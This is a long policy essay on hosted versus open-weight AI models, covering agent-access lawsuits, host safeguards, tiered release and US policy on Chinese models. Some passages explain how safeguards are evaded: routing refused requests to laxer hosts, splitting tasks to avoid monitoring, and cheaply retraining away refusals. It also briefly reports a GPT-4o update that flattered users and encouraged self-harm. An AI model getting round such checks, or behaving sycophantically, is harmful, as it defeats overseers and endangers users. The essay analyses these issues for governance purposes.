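These moves let people leave a host, replace it or control how they use it. Doctorow, Dash, Lane and Zuckerman are not arguing for defeating a host's safeguards, for example to make a hosted model help with malware. Malware harms strangers who had no say, while changing hosts or hiding an advertisement is a dispute between a user and a company. But if switching hosts takes one line in a settings file, a person can also get around one host's safeguards by sending a refused request to another host with weaker ones.

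### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has tested the argument in court. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how Comet works. It runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. When the user asks for an item, the agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief that EFF, Mozilla and others filed with the appeals court.

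Amazon had been restricting other companies' AI tools for some time. In August 2025 it added bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to the file that tells automated programs which parts of its site to avoid. It sued Perplexity that November, complaining that Perplexity's Comet browser didn't disclose when an agent was shopping and that the company had refused to stop when asked. Perplexity replied that customers were using their own assistants, with passwords stored only on their own devices. It said Amazon cared more about showing them ads and sponsored results, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Amazon also had competing products, including Buy For Me, which purchases goods from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

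On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. It found that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that the customers' permission didn't change this (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) gives the background). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect. On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer entered Amazon's computers with the agent's help. They rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

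Amazon changed its approach within a fortnight. It asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, Meta's new agent, and Meta declined. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and customers who had asked it to shop for them saw a pop-up about unauthorised AI agents. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law and accused the company of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

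Amazon's objections to Muse deserve consideration. It said that the agent didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the recommendations based on their shopping history. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app is a separate business that lists the restaurant's food, whereas the agent acts for someone who is already Amazon's customer. A closer comparison might be a shopper who sends a friend to the store with her card and a list.

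The August ruling protected Perplexity from one legal claim but didn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. These agents also may not act in the shopper's interest. Comet sends pictures of the user's shopping to Perplexity, and Muse belongs to a company that makes its money from advertising, so a shopper who avoids Amazon's sponsored results might see another company's instead. An agent running on a local model could read the page without sending it to any AI company. The court's reasoning should apply to such an agent at least as well, since every step would take place on the shopper's own machine.

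### What the law allows

Of the three kinds of American law that matter most here, contract is the simplest. A user accepts a website's terms of service when she opens an account, and if the terms forbid unofficial programs, the company can close her account or sue her. The appeals court noted that its decision left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might pursue them instead. Lawsuits against ordinary shoppers seem unlikely, but losing an account can hurt, especially one that holds years of conversations.

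Computer-access law is more frightening because it can carry criminal penalties. A company that sues under the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit had already decided that collecting publicly available data doesn't count as unauthorised access. Password-protected accounts raise a harder question. Facebook won an earlier case against Power Ventures, which gathered people's social-media accounts in one place. The judges in the Amazon case distinguished it from Facebook's, reasoning that Perplexity's customers, not Perplexity, did the accessing.

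They also worried that Amazon's theory could make people criminals merely for using an agent. But they limited the decision to this law and these facts, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Goldman thinks a toolmaker who does more of the work could become liable, at a point nobody can yet identify. The decision still matters because it was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and this statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). EFF says the risk of such claims comes up often when it advises programmers, even those who only make tools that help other people use websites in new ways.

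The third restriction is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks. A digital lock is a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the software on a phone. Officials can grant exemptions, including one that lets people unlock their own phones, but Doctorow complains that it doesn't let anyone give them a tool to do it. He puts the penalty for a first commercial offence at up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. The ban could affect someone who modifies a locked app or device. It doesn't stop a customer from changing hosts through official APIs or downloading an open-weight model, since neither involves breaking a lock.

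Laws can also help. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger, and in November 2025 Meta announced that it would start with two partners. Doctorow welcomes such rules as a minimum but expects the big companies to shape them, so he also wants the freedom to connect without the companies' permission.

Technology Liberation Front, a blog that favours free markets, objects to making that freedom general. It shares Doctorow's dislike of the digital-locks law, but it would let platform owners enforce contracts and property rights in court. It argues that rivals would have little reason to spend money building a better service if anyone could plug into a successful one. This objection has some force against unofficial programs that use a subscription more heavily than its price allows for, but little against a customer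 who pays for each request and moves her records to another host, because the threat of losing her gives both companies a reason to improve.

### The skill it takes

Doctorow concedes that people needed a lot of technical skill to control their own computing on the early internet. Ad blockers were an exception because they take a couple of clicks to install, and he wants everything else to become that easy. Dash admits that the software for using free AI models is still too clunky and technical for most people.

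Coding agents could help people who don't program get around a hostile server. A person describes the program she wants, and the agent writes it, runs it and corrects the errors. Few of the activists the Human Rights Foundation trains to use agents are likely to be programmers. In the past, users had to wait for a programmer with the same problem to write and share a workaround. Now a user could ask an agent for a small program that saves her conversations to her own disk in a form another model can read. If the host changes its export format, she can ask the agent to fix the program.

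This reply works best for things a host permits or can't prevent, such as exporting records, switching hosts and storing memory on the user's own computer. It is less convincing where the host tries to block the user. Microsoft had a team of professionals working on Messenger and still lost, because AOL controlled the servers. A user with a coding agent would face a company that has its own coding agents and sees every request her program makes.

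She may also be unable to tell whether the program is safe. A shopping agent may need her passwords and card details, and if she can't read code, she has to trust that the program doesn't leak them. Popular open-source tools have an advantage here because other people have probably looked at their code. The strongest coding models are also closed and hosted, so a host could refuse to help write a program that connects to its own service, although the user could take the job to a competitor or to an open-weight model. Using a coding agent doesn't remove the legal risk either. Doctorow says people may unlock their phones with tools they make themselves but not with tools that others give them, and it is hard to say which kind a tool is when a company's agent writes it at the owner's request.

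## The case for keeping powerful models on controlled servers

If one host refuses a request, the user can take it to a laxer host or to a model running at home. Advocates of user control see this as a freedom. People who favour hosting worry about users who want to break into a hospital's computers, for example. They accept that hosts can mistreat users, but argue that somebody should be able to act when a powerful model turns out to be dangerous, and that it is too late to do so once the weights are public.

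### Structured access

A developer that publishes a model gives people both the use of it and the weights that produce its answers. In *Structured access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use the model but keep the weights. The developer would have to limit what people did with the system and stop them from escaping those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The second task is very hard on a machine the user owns, because everything she needs to change is already there.

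An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which researchers and companies could use through an API while OpenAI kept the weights. Shevlane explains in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that OpenAI prohibited uses such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor use and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Labs weren't sharing many of their most capable models at the time, so Shevlane's proposal for this kind of access would have opened some models as well as restricting others. He also wanted labs to let outside researchers analyse a model's inner workings without receiving the weights.

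Shevlane hoped that structured access would help with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once it has. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to host it first. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so sellers of closed models aren't the only ones who recognise this difference.

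### What a host can do

A company that hosts a model can check who is using it. This matters because much security work involves code that can prove a flaw is real but could also help an intruder exploit it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, using the example of a published flaw in software for building websites. If an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, it declines and offers a program that checks for the faulty version. A user whom OpenAI has vetted as a defender gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. GPT-5.5 still won't run the exploit against a live website for that user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, will.

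Individuals who want the extra access have to pass a government ID check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, from September 2026 they also need a hardware-backed passkey, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over a vetted person's account. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because without them a banned fraudster can open another account in a minute with a new email address.

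Filters are meant to stop a dangerous answer before anyone receives it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it added new filters for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which could pass Fable's abilities to a model without its safeguards. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block to most biology and chemistry, partly because the underlying model could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist would have run into them constantly.

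Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. They hinder anything that takes many requests, such as writing thousands of scam messages or collecting answers for distillation. They also slow down attacks on the filters. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a filter, an attacker limited to 100 attempts a day will need about 100 days on average, which gives the host many chances to notice. An attacker running his own copy of the model could switch the filter off.

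A more careful attacker splits a job into requests that each look harmless. The host can catch this only by storing requests and comparing them over time. Anthropic requires all traffic, including that of business customers, to be stored for 30 days on Fable 5, on Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with some filters lifted) and on future models of similar ability. The company says it won't train on these records and will log every time an employee looks at them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is also preparing a system that would run the checks on records in the customer's own storage, which should reduce the loss of privacy.

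When one of these measures fails, the host can change it for everybody at once. Anthropic did this after the bypass of Fable 5's filters in June 2026, though it admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

A host can also give a few users access first. In April 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and security companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. This was meant to let defenders repair the flaws before attackers got a comparable tool. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with filters. The latest unfiltered version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

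As a last resort, the host can quickly withdraw a model, though this also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

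### What survives a download

A developer loses each of these controls over a downloaded copy of a model, as Toh and Jain argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Some weaker versions of the controls remain.

| What a host can do | What remains for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Check identities | A download site can check the first person, who can pass the file on |
| Ban users | The developer can sue over a breach of the licence, if it learns of one |
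| Filter requests and answers | The developer can publish a filter with the model; the user can turn it off |
| Limit the rate of requests | Only the speed of the user's hardware |
| Monitor requests | Nothing, unless the user or another host keeps records |
| Update safeguards | The developer can publish a new version; users may ignore it |
| Stage access | This works until the developer publishes the weights |
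| Withdraw the model | The developer can stop offering the file; existing copies still run |

Legal protections look weak in practice. Users allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that such protections offer little practical security once weights are public. Releasing a model in stages is more useful, though it can only catch dangers that someone notices before the weights are public. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

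A downloaded model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, but users can undo that training cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to make such training harder to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other teams test these methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most people couldn't remove the safeguards themselves, but one skilled team can do it and upload the result for everyone else.

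Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because adding missing knowledge to a model is harder than overriding a refusal. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The resulting model had little knowledge of biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when a user put a textbook or scientific paper in the prompt. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

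A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can use every control in the table on its own service, but a criminal can switch to a host that doesn't use them.

### A danger discovered after a month

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. On 31 March a university team finds that the model can take over a type of controller used in water-treatment plants, an ability the developer's tests had missed.

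If the model is hosted, the developer can block every question about these controllers that evening, though some plant engineers lose a useful assistant for a while. The developer can then search its stored requests, which go back thirty days, just far enough to cover the period since release. If it finds an account that has already used the ability, it can close the account and warn the plants. Over the next few weeks it trains a narrower filter, while giving the controller's manufacturer unrestricted access to the model to look for flaws. If the filter doesn't work, the developer can withdraw the model. It can't take back answers the model has already given, and it may miss an attacker who spread questions over several accounts.

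If people have downloaded the model, the developer can take down the file and publish a corrected version, but the attacker still has the old one after the plant engineers install the new one. The developer has no record of anyone's requests, so it can't tell whether an attack is under way. Tse and colleagues say that everyone else then has to respond. In this case, the manufacturer would have to repair the controllers and the plants would have to install the repair.

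In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

How much the ability to recall a model is worth depends on how long everyone else needs to protect themselves. Let h be the number of days from discovery until the host has a working fix, and d the number until defenders have repaired the weak point. Hosting then shortens the danger by

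d − h

days. If the host needs two days and the plants need 60, it saves 58 days. For a flaw that everyone can repair in a week, it saves five. The sum assumes that the host's fix works and that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

### When attack outruns defence

In biology, d could be years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a statement on the company's website in July 2026, shortly after Nvidia and its co-signatories published their letter in favour of open weights. He agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open models, but he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought that powerful open models might carry more risk than closed ones, because it is very hard to monitor their use or apply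 safeguards to them, and nobody can withdraw their weights after release.

He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable enough model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development and rollout of Covid-19 vaccines. If defence takes two years and a host can withdraw the model in two days, withdrawing it shortens the danger by 728 days.

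The letter on NVIDIA's website argues instead that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. This assumes that attackers will have strong models whatever the big companies do, in which case withholding weights mainly hurts defenders. It also assumes that defenders can turn what they learn into protection fairly quickly. That is plausible for software, where a programmer can write a fix in an afternoon and send it around the world, though a hospital may take months to install it. Protection against a virus takes longer because a vaccine needs trials and factories. The letter is about cyberattacks and Amodei's example is a virus, so both could be right about their own case.

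Amodei assumes that keeping weights private keeps a model's abilities from attackers, and that would-be bioterrorists mostly lack knowledge, which a model can supply, rather than laboratory skill. He presents the biological danger as a worry and wants tests to settle whether it is real. His side also has to assume that a host can tell defenders from attackers. Anthropic has been extending access to Mythos models to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it says it hopes such programmes will give defenders a permanent advantage.

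A large bank can probably get onto such a list, but a small water company may not have anyone with the time to apply. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own systems, which can speed up their response to an attack. They think the effect on overall risk depends on whether defences improve faster than open models do and faster than attackers can get hold of those models.

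Recall also loses its value when another model with the same ability becomes available to download. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this objection: restricting one service does little to prevent misuse once the ability has spread. If c is the number of days from discovery until a comparable open-weight model appears, hosting shortens the danger by

min(d, c) − h

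days, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Epoch AI's average lag between closed and open models is four months. If the discovery comes a month after release, c is about 90 days, and the 728 days saved in the biology example shrink to 88. That is only an average, and a particular ability might take much longer to appear in an open model. Even so, one careful company can't buy the world two years by hosting its own model. Other developers would have to hold back the same ability, or at least train their models without it.

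### Somebody has to do the maintenance

Most people never ask a model for help making a virus or attacking a water plant, but they may still prefer that a company host it. *The case against local LLMs* argues that central management is more about labour than control. Its author, Vivek Haldar, enjoys running models on his own computer, but he compares it to running one's own email server, which anyone can do with free software and few people want to do. Somebody has to look after the network and storage and keep up with updates and security patches. Early factories likewise generated their own electricity until the grid arrived.

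The safety argument for hosted models is stronger because it applies to careless owners as well as malicious ones. A dentist's office, for example, might set up a local model to draft letters to patients, then lose the receptionist who installed it. A year later, nobody there knows how to update the model or has heard about a security flaw in the program that runs it. On a hosted service, the company's staff would have fixed the flaw without the dentist needing to know about it.

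Haldar's argument doesn't require closed weights. The dentist could pay a company to run and maintain an open-weight model. The comparison with electricity also slightly supports the case for user-run models, since a power company doesn't read its customers' letters or decide which appliances they may plug in. As coding agents get better at installing and repairing software, running a local model may also take less work.

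### Who controls the host

Many of a host's safety controls serve its business equally well, and none of these arguments shows that it will use them only for safety. Anthropic's filter against distillation may keep dangerous abilities away from careless people, but it also makes it harder for companies to build competing models. A user who encounters a filter can't easily tell which purpose it serves. Thirty days of stored requests could reveal an attack in preparation or a customer's plans for a new product. A firm that gets the strongest model early can repair its systems sooner, but it may also get ahead of a rival still waiting for approval.

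OpenAI decided by itself what people could do with GPT-3. Shevlane suggested handing such decisions to a trusted and neutral third party, with government regulation perhaps following later. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies set the terms of access. They concede that restricting the most capable models concentrates power, and that weights leak anyway. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets a copy without the host's filters, and the developer can't withdraw it.

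Government control has its own problems. The order of June 2026 cut off Fable 5's users for more than two weeks, after a report that Amazon researchers had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order cut users off over something they could have done with a model they could download.

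## Proposals to keep most models open and restrict the most dangerous

The June order against Fable 5 did not cover Kimi K2.7. Some researchers want rules that would treat models with the same dangerous abilities alike. Under their proposals, anyone could still download most models, and developers would withhold only those that tests showed to be dangerous.

### Sorting models by what they can do

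This approach is usually called tiered release. A developer tests a finished model before publishing it, and if the results exceed a threshold, only people who meet certain conditions get access.

Developers mostly set their own thresholds at present. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the result. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, which beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. R1 may have been less dangerous, since those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons. But Anthropic hadn't disclosed its tests, so outsiders had no good way to compare the two models' risks.

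The three researchers propose that AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute) set common thresholds for restricting models. Specialists in fields like biology would advise the institutes, much as a scientific board advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on advances in chemistry. Developers could publish most models as they do now. If a model was above the threshold but useful to science, vetted researchers could download it, the way approved scientists get health data from UK Biobank. Others could study it in a sandbox, an isolated system where they could use the model without obtaining its weights. The researchers accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share even in these ways, which would leave most of the world without them.

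They don't say where the thresholds should be, and their example from biology suggests that experts would struggle to agree on them. The US National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised design tools and found they couldn't yet produce a pandemic virus on their own. The RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Both thought that making a biological weapon still took a lot of human expertise. But an institute that followed RAND would probably set a stricter threshold than one that followed the Academies.

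Toh and Jain, writing in September 2026, propose a more exact rule. Examiners would judge a model on four scales and assign it to the highest tier that any of them indicates:

tier = max(C, A, D, U)

Here C is the tier for the model's capability, A the tier for its autonomy, D the tier for the field it works in, and U the tier for its intended use and safety record. Anyone could download a tier 1 model, even anonymously. Some tier 2 models would also have open weights, while others would require users to register and prove their identity. Developers would never publish the weights of a tier 3 model. Only vetted organisations could use one, and there would be a record of what they did with it.

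Suppose a company offers a small model for teaching biology, but tests show that it can plan experiments with dangerous viruses. Its intended use alone would put it in tier 1, but its capability puts it in tier 3, and a harmless purpose can't lower that tier.

The autonomy scale is harder to apply, because a model's autonomy depends partly on the program around it. The scale runs from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Someone could download a model that examiners had scored at 1 and make it more autonomous by connecting it to OpenClaw. Toh and Jain recognise the broader problem that a safety test of a published model is little guide to the versions that other people make from it. They would therefore check whether a model's safeguards survive hostile retraining, and could place the model one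 tier higher until its developer had shown that they do.

Internationally, Toh and Jain would like the independent body that defines the tiers to work like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that computers use to communicate. The task force can't force anyone to follow its standards, but people do because their computers couldn't communicate with others otherwise. A developer who ignored a release tier would face no similar loss and might gain customers, so a government would need to enforce the tiers.

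The phrase "most models" may also be misleading. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier, so it would very likely include the best open-weight model, which is only a few months behind the leader. Nearly every other open model could stay on download sites, but the few that compete with Claude and ChatGPT would disappear. A firm that had left a closed supplier for an open model of similar quality would notice the change, though a firm that uses an open model to sort customer emails might not.

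Neither proposal comes with evidence that tiers reduce harm. The experiments that Toh and Jain cite show how cheaply people can remove a published model's safeguards. Those results are a reason to be careful about publishing models, but they don't show that examiners could sort models correctly or that developers would comply.

### Washington and the Chinese models

American politicians have argued more about where a model comes from than about how dangerous it is. In 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways to discourage companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026). One was to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing them without a licence. Another was to let companies host Chinese models only if they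 guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation stopped these plans. In June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

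In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On 20 July Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that copied American models through distillation.

By the end of that week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration supported open weights and called ordinary distillation a normal part of AI development, but treated large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft. American and British government testers reported the same week that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. A rule restricting only the most dangerous models might therefore not have applied to Kimi K3, the model that had started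 the dispute.

Nvidia published its letter in defence of open weights on 24 July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The letter didn't mention China, but it asked policymakers not to treat distillation itself as misappropriation. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic didn't. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

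### Amodei's three measures

In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei explained the company's position. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He asked for three other measures.

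Amodei's first proposal is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks China can't make enough chips of its own to overtake the United States. This argument applies whether or not a model has open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army.

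Amodei's second measure is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

He also wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Examiners would look for hacking skill, biological danger and alignment problems (roughly, a model's tendency to act against its makers' intentions). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because it too has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

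Mike Masnick (2026), the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, replied two days later that Amodei opposed a ban on open models but wanted to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He objected mainly to the distillation measure, arguing that tests would find a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors. He was less critical of the tests, calling safety testing important, but he feared that legal requirements would turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies could afford.

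Masnick's argument about distillation misses part of Amodei's reasoning. A test before release can't catch a model that the Chinese army keeps to itself, but making American models harder to copy might slow that model's development. Amodei and Masnick agree that distilled models stay behind the originals. The security case for making copying harder depends largely on how much a few months matter to military power, which neither of them shows.

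Amodei had already answered part of the objection about cost by exempting less capable models, so a university that published a small model would pay nothing. A small company with a very capable open model would still have to pay, and neither man estimates how much.

Tests could also amount to a ban even if they were free. The developer of a closed model can argue that its filters and identity checks make a dangerous ability safe to offer, but the developer of an open model can't rely on these because users can remove them. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. Government and company testers found that it refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, and that an estimated $4,400 of work cut this to between 3%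 and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If passing required safeguards that users couldn't remove this way, Zhipu could not have published the model, while a company with an equally skilled closed model might have passed.

People who worry about hacking would say that the test had worked, but people who rely on open models would have lost one of the best. Amodei argues that tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio into training methods that might make open weights safer. Until such methods work, though, a strict test would block many of the most capable open models, and the threshold would matter more than the principle that everyone takes the same test.

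### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no open ones, so it would benefit from having fewer cheap competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic for customers, and OpenAI also publishes an open model. Forlini suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

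If OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in making their own chips, Nvidia will depend more on selling chips to people who run open models. Replit, a coding service that signed the letter, builds on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models are cheap. Chinese developers hope to win customers around the world, and some may raise their prices later. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), these developers are making heavy losses with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

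### From the August framework to the House report

The White House completed a framework for testing models around the start of August. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, but the framework leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, who thought this could help Chinese open-source companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with Nvidia's side that banning open models was a terrible idea, but argued that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. The framework seems to have its priorities backwards, because it leaves out the models that companies can't withdraw after release.

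In September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. But two members of the House had introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, and the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. Anthropic had also made its models harder to distil. By the company's own figures, its measures had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90–99%, and it had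 banned tens of thousands of accounts. It admitted that the measures could disrupt legitimate users.

In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule on access to chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* presented the rule and the labs' clampdown on distillation as a serious threat to Chinese developers. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), limits on overseas data centres and the labs' safeguards had delayed releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. So two of Amodei's measures, on chips and distillation, were having some effect by late November. Only his proposal for mandatory testing would apply equally to American and Chinese models, and testing was still voluntary and covered only closed models.

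On 18 November Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose this on its website (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped the rule would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

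Two days later, the Republican chairmen of the House homeland security and China committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the previous year's downloads on the main site for open models. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, was handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, a food delivery company, had paid a Chinese developer for the models it used.

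The chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. On the day the report came out, they asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

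DoorDash's evidence to the investigation weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that most other uses could switch to another model almost immediately. This is only one company's estimate, but it suggests that replacing a model is often much easier than replacing the equipment on thousands of phone masts.

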